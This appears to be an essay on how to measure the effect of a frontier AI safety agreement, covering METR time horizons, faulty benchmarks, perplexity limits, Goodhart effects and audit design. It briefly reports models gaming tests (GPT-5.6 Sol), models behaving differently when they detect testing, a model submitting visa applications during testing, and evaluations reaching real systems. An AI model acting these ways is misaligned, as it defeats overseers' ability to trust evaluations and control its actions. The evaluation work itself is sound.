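Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks. Its time horizon is 32 hours if b is 1 and 128 hours if b is 0.5. Only results on longer tasks can show which estimate is right, and 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set take eight hours or more.

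The lengths of the tasks are uncertain as well. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting them could reduce the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. A constant 30% error would cancel out in comparisons between years, but this error mainly affects the most capable models, so it may grow as models improve and make progress look faster than it is.

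METR also doesn't test every model and warns against treating its chart as a complete record. At one point in 2026 it had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A flat stretch in the chart after an agreement might only mean that METR hadn't tested the best new models yet.

Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks. Naam argues that tests with automatic scoring favour clear-cut tasks over the messier work people do in practice. If an agreement led companies to move researchers from improving AI's programming to improving its other skills, progress on METR's tasks might slow while overall progress did not.

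METR has begun to make its time-horizon measure more realistic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a November update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Because the tasks changed, an evaluator can't simply compare a figure from before the update with one from after it.

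### Faulty tests and changing scores

In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that companies had long used to compare models. It chose problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. As models neared the highest score these faults allowed, their progress would have appeared to slow, and observers could have credited the slowdown to an agreement signed at that time. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which can raise scores without improving ability.

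In June, Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of the problems in its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, so scores from before and after the correction aren't directly comparable.

A score can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI systems learn new skills, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with a neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. An evaluator who used one harness before an agreement and the other after it would measure a change of about 37 points even if the model were the same.

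The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, so one faulty test matters less, but it is still imprecise over short periods. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with a confidence interval from 149 to 157. The leading score has recently grown by about 15 points a year, so that interval spans about half a year's growth. If an agreement cut growth by a third, the index would be only 5 points lower after one year. After three years it would be 15 points lower, which would be much easier to detect.

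The index also provides little information about models that companies don't release. If an agreement led companies to delay releases but they kept developing models at the same speed, the index would flatten. That would be a real effect on releases, but an evaluator could easily mistake it for an effect on development.

### What can company safety scores and published policies show?

Some company safety scores, such as those by Wang and colleagues, rely on public documents, so they can rise just because a company publishes more. Suppose a company earns 10 of 30 points, then signs an agreement that requires it to publish its existing security rules. Its score might rise to 16 although its security hasn't changed. A change in the scoring method could also raise the score without any change in security.

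Published policies are good evidence of what a company has adopted and when, especially if somebody keeps the old versions, but they are weak evidence of what the company does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. It recommends giving auditors secure access to private information, including training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. With that access, an auditor could check whether a new policy changed the company's practices or only described what it was already doing.

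### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

Limiting the speed of AI development requires a way to measure it. Dario Amodei calls for a legal speed limit in his second essay on pacing (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Anthropic prefers to measure what models can do but has not proposed a specific measure.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits they won't cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. The limits would be based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other measures. Sam Altman connected the idea with the White House Accord, so perplexity might one day be used to measure what the Accord achieved.

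A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

A lower number means better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives several of OpenAI's figures. The middle column below shows each one as the typical probability of the correct token (a geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms.

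| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Important results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities, which OpenAI can't yet predict |

Perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power, because it also reflects better training methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers it an improvement for that reason.

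However, Pachocki himself said that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories, according to Mint's *Explained*. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms of the probabilities they give its tokens add up to −900 for both. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens gets a log-perplexity of 0.90, while one that divides it into 900 gets 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but the companies would still be using different test texts. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its internal code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Rivals couldn't run the same test unless OpenAI shared that code.

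Perplexity also does not reflect improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason at length. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. If companies had agreed in 2023 to keep perplexity near GPT-4's level, an evaluator would have found excellent compliance while models became far more capable.

Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible value. A drop from 0.80 to 0.70 removes a quarter of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.40, but half if it is 0.60. Pachocki expects perplexity to fall more slowly as models approach the minimum, while each small reduction brings a larger increase in ability. An evaluator could therefore mistake a natural slowdown in the score for restraint.

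The past trend is uncertain too. Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph may come from how the company took its measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test sample is small. For now, perplexity seems most useful for tracking successive models from one company, as long as the test text and tokens stay the same.

### When the measure becomes the target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Suppose a company releases 10 models a year and pays for 100 hours of outside testing on each of four. If it then promises to have 70% of its models tested, it could divide the same 400 hours among seven models, giving each about 57 hours. The share tested would rise from 40% to 70% without any additional testing. If a tester needs 80 hours to find a serious flaw, the change would make the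 models less safe.

A limit on perplexity would give companies a reason to make their models look weaker. A company could include less code in its training data, so the model would do worse on a test made of code. It could also stop pretraining just before reaching the limit and put more effort into later stages of training. Neither would break the limit, and the second could produce a very capable model.

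Models can also game a test without anyone at the company intending it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing them. A model might then behave well during the test and differently elsewhere.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures instead of only checking those a company selects, and that they guard against companies gaming their criteria. But keeping criteria secret makes it harder for companies to know what an agreement requires of them. A reasonable compromise is to use the published measure to check compliance, and another measure that companies have no reason to manipulate to estimate the agreement's effect.

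### How can an evaluator separate the two?

An evaluator can keep the test fixed by running old and new models on the same tasks, with the same harness and scoring rules. Suppose the best model before an agreement scored 40 on that year's test, and the best model two years later scores 60 on a harder one. If the old model scores only 30 on the harder test, the gain on that test is 30 points, rather than the 20-point difference between the original scores. METR re-measured older models when it enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228, and found that their estimated time horizons changed mainly because of the new tasks and random noise.

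Giving old and new models the same test requires companies to keep the old models available. It also works badly over long periods, because a test hard enough for a new model may be impossible for an old one. In that case, an evaluator can use a chain of overlapping tests, each covering a few generations of models.

The same idea works for incidents if companies keep their logs. In the example at the start, running the new detection methods on logs from the year before the agreement might find 15 of the 20 incidents instead of 5. Comparing 15 with the 9 found after the agreement gives the correct fall of 40%. But the old logs must contain enough detail for the new methods to work.

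**Capture-recapture.** Biologists developed this method to estimate how many animals live in an area, and medical researchers use it to estimate how many cases of a disease doctors have missed. It needs two independent lists. Suppose a company's own monitoring finds 6 of the incidents after the agreement, outside evaluators also find 6, and 3 incidents are on both lists. Together they have found 9. The evaluators found half of the incidents on the company's list, which suggests that they find about half of all incidents, so the estimated total is

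(6 × 6) / 3 = 12.

The estimate is too low if both lists tend to contain the same obvious incidents, or if the company shows its list to the evaluators. It is too high if the evaluators avoid looking where the company has already looked. It is also unstable when the numbers are small. With 2 incidents on both lists the estimate would be 18, and with 4 it would be 9. Measuring a change also requires two lists from before the agreement, when there may have been no outside evaluators to make one.

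In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units and found more recorded errors in those with better leadership. She suspected that nurses in those units were more willing to discuss mistakes. A research assistant who didn't know her hypothesis, the error rates or the leadership scores interviewed the staff and ranked the units by how open they were. This ranking closely matched the order of the units by recorded errors, which supported her explanation.

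An evaluator of an AI agreement could remove names and dates from incident reports, shuffle the reports and ask outsiders to rate how serious each incident was. Reviewers who decide whether a model cheated could work without knowing which model it was, though they might recognise its style. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how cheating was treated, so even a small bias in those decisions could matter.

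The people who measure an outcome also need to be free to publish what they find. METR (2026) let Anthropic review and edit the summary of its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information.

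## How should an evaluation be arranged before an agreement takes effect?

An evaluator who starts after an agreement has taken effect can't measure what companies did before it. Nobody scored the companies before they signed the 2023 commitments, and nobody seems to have recorded forecasts before the White House Accord. But some of the Accord's requirements haven't taken effect yet, so an evaluator who starts in December 2026 can still collect part of a baseline.

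On 3 December the government's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, and they agreed on dates. By 31 December, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls into practice. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no date for finishing an audit or having the controls fully in operation.

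The Accord accepts either an auditor or an evaluator, and two of the six companies had outside evaluators before anyone set the deadline. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had begun to get "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If all six companies have an auditor or evaluator by the end of the year, the December meeting can have caused at most four of them to get one, though the Accord itself might have influenced all six.

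### An evaluation plan for the Accord

A company could meet every deadline without improving its controls, so the main outcome should be how well the controls work. An outside team could test this by running AI agents that attempt forbidden actions, such as entering a system without permission, and counting how many attempts each company's controls stop. Incident counts can rise simply because monitoring improves, but this test avoids that problem because the team knows how many attempts it made. The agents should run in a sealed copy of the company's systems, since some of the incidents of 2026 began as evaluations that reached real computers.

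| Outcome | Record to make before the deadlines | Result a year later that would count against an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Planted violations that the controls stop (main outcome) | 1,000 attempts at each company | Signatories improve no more than outsiders |
| Faults in the controls that the company repairs within 30 days | Every fault it found in 2026, with dates | Repairs to ordinary software speed up just as much |
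| What the auditor may see and publish | Contracts and drafts since June 2026 | The terms match what the company planned before it knew about the Accord |
| What the board reviews | Minutes since January 2025 | The board already reviewed the same kind of reports |

The team should use the same agents in both years, or a change in the agents could be mistaken for a change in the controls. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments on people who use AI, recommends fixing the model version for a similar reason. A second set of attempts with the newest agents would show whether the controls had kept up with more capable models.

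By December the companies have known about the Accord for over two months, so they may already have improved their controls because of it. An evaluator should ask each company for a copy of the controls it used in June, before the Hugging Face attack, and run the same attempts against that copy. Any improvement between June and December could be a response to the incidents or to the Accord, so the evaluator should report it separately.

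Amazon and Microsoft could serve as the comparison group, if they agreed to take part. If controls stop about 60% of attempts, 200 attempts at each of the eight companies would leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and 1,000 attempts at each would reduce it to about 3.5. More attempts can't remove the risk that something unrelated to the agreement happens at Amazon or Microsoft, so the plan also compares repairs to the AI controls with repairs to ordinary software at the same company.

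The plan should state the smallest effect that would matter, say 5 points. An estimate of zero with a range from −3.5 to 3.5 would then count against the Accord, while one with a range from −20 to 20 would mean only that the evaluation was too imprecise to tell.

The Accord is only one of several possible reasons Anthropic and OpenAI hired evaluators. On 12 September, 17 days before they signed it, the heads of both companies promised to bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic mentioned both its promise and the Accord when it announced METR's access. OpenAI mentioned only the Accord, and Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI is retreating from its earlier, stronger promise.

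Legal and political pressure could also explain the timing. California sued OpenAI the week the company announced its assessors, and the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Two days before Anthropic's announcement, *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that one of Anthropic's models had submitted visa applications during testing, which led to the task force's first action.

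Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are therefore more informative, because they don't seem to have made a similar promise in September. If they give auditors as much access as METR has at Anthropic, the Accord is more likely to be a cause. If they sign narrow contracts in the last week of December, the Accord probably caused the contracts but may not have changed much else.

### Publishing the analysis plan first

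Suppose an evaluator has four outcomes, three possible baselines and two comparison groups. That allows 24 different analyses. If the agreement had no effect and the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance is

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%.

The analyses would overlap, so the real chance is lower. But an evaluator who looks at all 24 and reports the most striking one can easily mistake luck for an effect. Before collecting the results, the evaluator can prevent this by publicly registering the plan and forecasts of what would happen without the agreement. The evaluator can still change the plan later but has to give the date and the reason.

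In medicine, registration seems to have made reports of significant benefit much less common. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported on large heart treatment trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only two did. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed, such as better ordinary care for patients in the control groups.

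Evaluators can publish a plan for assessing a frontier AI agreement, and doing so takes few resources. The companies shouldn't write the plan, because they could choose outcomes on which they already expect to improve.

### Getting the data without exposing trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to keep some safety information private, but they can also use secrecy to control an evaluation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's assessors, will work inside the company for four months. But OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff the assessors speak to. An evaluator who counted only signed contracts would treat this arrangement the same as METR's at Anthropic.

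Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only a few members of an audit team, at the company's offices and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The board could get the full report while the public gets a shortened one. They also propose four levels of audit assurance, with auditors relying less on the company's word at each higher level. An evaluator could use those levels to compare the signatories' contracts.

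Someone estimating the Accord's effect needs less information than an auditor, mostly dates and counts. A company could agree in advance that its auditor will publish a fixed list of figures, such as the number of faults found and the number repaired within 30 days, whatever they turn out to be. None of these figures would help a competitor copy a model.

A company could also preserve its baseline without showing it to anyone yet. It would put the December records in a file and publish the file's hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the contents. A year later the auditor recalculates the code, which won't match the published one if even one character of the file has changed. The company therefore can't rewrite its records later without being detected, but the hash doesn't show that the records were accurate when they were filed.

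### Random auditors, random order and phased starts

In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results of a two-year experiment on pollution audits. Many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to be audited every year, and they chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system. Under it, auditors were assigned to factories at random and paid from a central fund, and independent teams repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

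Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. Because the new system changed several things at once, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

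The Accord's signatories also choose their own auditors. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessor's team. The companies could instead pay into a common fund that assigns qualified auditors by lottery. The lottery would also give evaluators the instrument that the Accord lacks. Repeating the measurements would be harder than in Gujarat, where two competent teams should get similar readings from the same chimney. The Accord leaves the testing method open, so two teams could reach different conclusions about the same AI model.

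Designers can also introduce a requirement at different times in different places and choose the order at random. Mexico did this in the late 1990s with a programme that paid poor families to keep their children in school. It began in 320 villages and reached another 186 about a year and a half later, so the second group showed what would have happened without the payments.

Six companies are too few for a randomized starting order to work well. If three of them start first, there are 20 ways to choose them, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 5%. If they start in pairs, there are 90 possible orders, and the smallest p-value is about 1.1%. Both are above the 0.5% threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes for new causal claims. The companies waiting to start would also copy the first ones or prepare early.

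Randomising within companies is more promising. The Accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas that controls should cover. Suppose auditors can examine one area at each company every quarter, and a separate lottery at each company decides which area comes first. With six companies, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible outcomes for the first quarter, so the p-value can be as low as about 0.14%. An outside team then plants violations in all three areas. If controls stop 80% of the attempts in audited areas and 72% in areas still waiting, the audits raised the share stopped by an estimated 8 percentage points. The estimate would be too low if one team runs the controls in several areas and applies what it learns from the first audit to the rest.

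This would measure the effect of the audits, which is different from the effect of the Accord. If four of the six companies would have hired similar auditors anyway, the Accord caused audits at only two. Its average effect through audits across the six companies would then be 8 × 2/6, or about 2.7 points.

### Is it wrong to make a safeguard wait?

Delaying an audit leaves in place any serious fault it would have found in a company's controls, and the people who would be harmed never agreed to take part in an experiment. This is a strong objection to phasing in anything that every company can do immediately. For example, six board committees can all meet in January, so it would be wrong to make three of them wait until summer to create a control group.

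Audits are different if there aren't enough auditors, because a lottery then changes which areas wait without making the queue any longer. METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Brundage and colleagues list the need for more audit providers among the field's most urgent problems. In the example above, there are 18 areas to audit and the auditors can do six each quarter, so six areas wait one quarter and another six wait two, whatever the order.

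California's workplace safety inspectors had a similar problem. They couldn't visit every site in the most dangerous industries, so they chose some at random. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces that the inspectors visited with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%).

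Choosing the order of audits by lottery can put a dangerous area behind a safe one. Auditors should deal with obvious emergencies first and draw lots only among areas they can't rank by risk. If an early audit finds a fault that other companies may share, the auditors should warn everyone immediately, even though this weakens the comparison. Someone other than the evaluator should also decide whether the queue is unavoidable, since the evaluator benefits from having a control group.

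### Reporting what remains uncertain

An evaluation of the Accord will probably have to rely partly on comparisons that nobody randomised, so a hidden confounder could explain some or all of an apparent effect. Sensitivity analysis asks how strong that confounder would have to be. In a simple case,

error = (confounder's effect on the outcome) × (difference in how common it is between the groups).

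In the invented example of outside testing, the estimated effect was 5 percentage points. Suppose some chief executives worry much more about AI risk than others, nobody has measured this, and such worry raises testing by 20 percentage points. This difference would account for the whole estimate if such worry were 25 percentage points more common among signatories than among non-signatories, because 20 × 0.25 = 5.

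To judge whether that is plausible, an evaluator can compare it with a measured confounder. Suppose having mostly large customers raises testing by 8 points and is 30 points more common among signatories. Customer size then accounts for 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 points of the difference between the groups. Worry about AI risk would have to account for about twice as much to remove the effect, which is quite possible. Several weaker confounders together could also remove it.

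Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues used a similar argument in 1959 to defend the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. A hidden trait could explain all of that only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could name such a trait. In the testing example, signatories test 70% of their models instead of the expected 65%, only 1.08 times as many. A confounder that was slightly more common among signatories could explain that difference if it affected testing strongly enough. Sensitivity analysis is therefore much more likely to support a claim about a large effect than a small one.

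The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds, which give the range of effects consistent with the data under almost no assumptions. If signatories test 70% of their models, the share without the agreement could have been from 0% to 100%, so the effect is between −30 and +70 percentage points. If we assume that the share wouldn't have fallen below its starting level of 40%, the effect is between −30 and +30. If we also assume that the agreement didn't reduce testing, it is between 0 and +30. Readers can see how much each assumption narrows the range and reject any they don't believe.

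Bounds are especially useful when companies withhold records. Suppose signatories release 100 models but disclose testing records for only 80, which show that outsiders tested 56. The reported share is 70%. But if outsiders tested none of the other 20, the true share is 56%, and if they tested all of them, it is 76%. With a baseline of 65%, the effect is between −9 and +11 points. The lower end should be taken seriously, because companies have more reason to hide missing tests than completed ones.

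An evaluator should also show how the estimate changes across a range of baselines. The expert forecasts in this table are invented, and the other figures come from earlier versions of the same example.

| Baseline | Share tested without the agreement | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| No change since signing | 40% | +30 points |
| Earlier trend continues | 65% | +5 points |
| Same rise in points as outsiders | 65% | +5 points |
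| Same growth in odds as outsiders | 69% | +1 point |
| Middle half of expert forecasts | 60% to 72% | −2 to +10 points |

If the published plan had ruled out the first baseline because testing was rising before anyone signed, the evaluator could report an effect of about 5 points, with a plausible range from −2 to +10. This range reflects only the choice of baseline, so any sampling error would widen it.

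Missing records would widen the range of possible effects much more. If the true share tested could be anywhere from 56% to 76% and the baseline from 60% to 72%, the effect could be from −16 to +16 points. Getting the 20 missing records would shrink the range from 32 points to about 12, even if the experts never agreed on a baseline.
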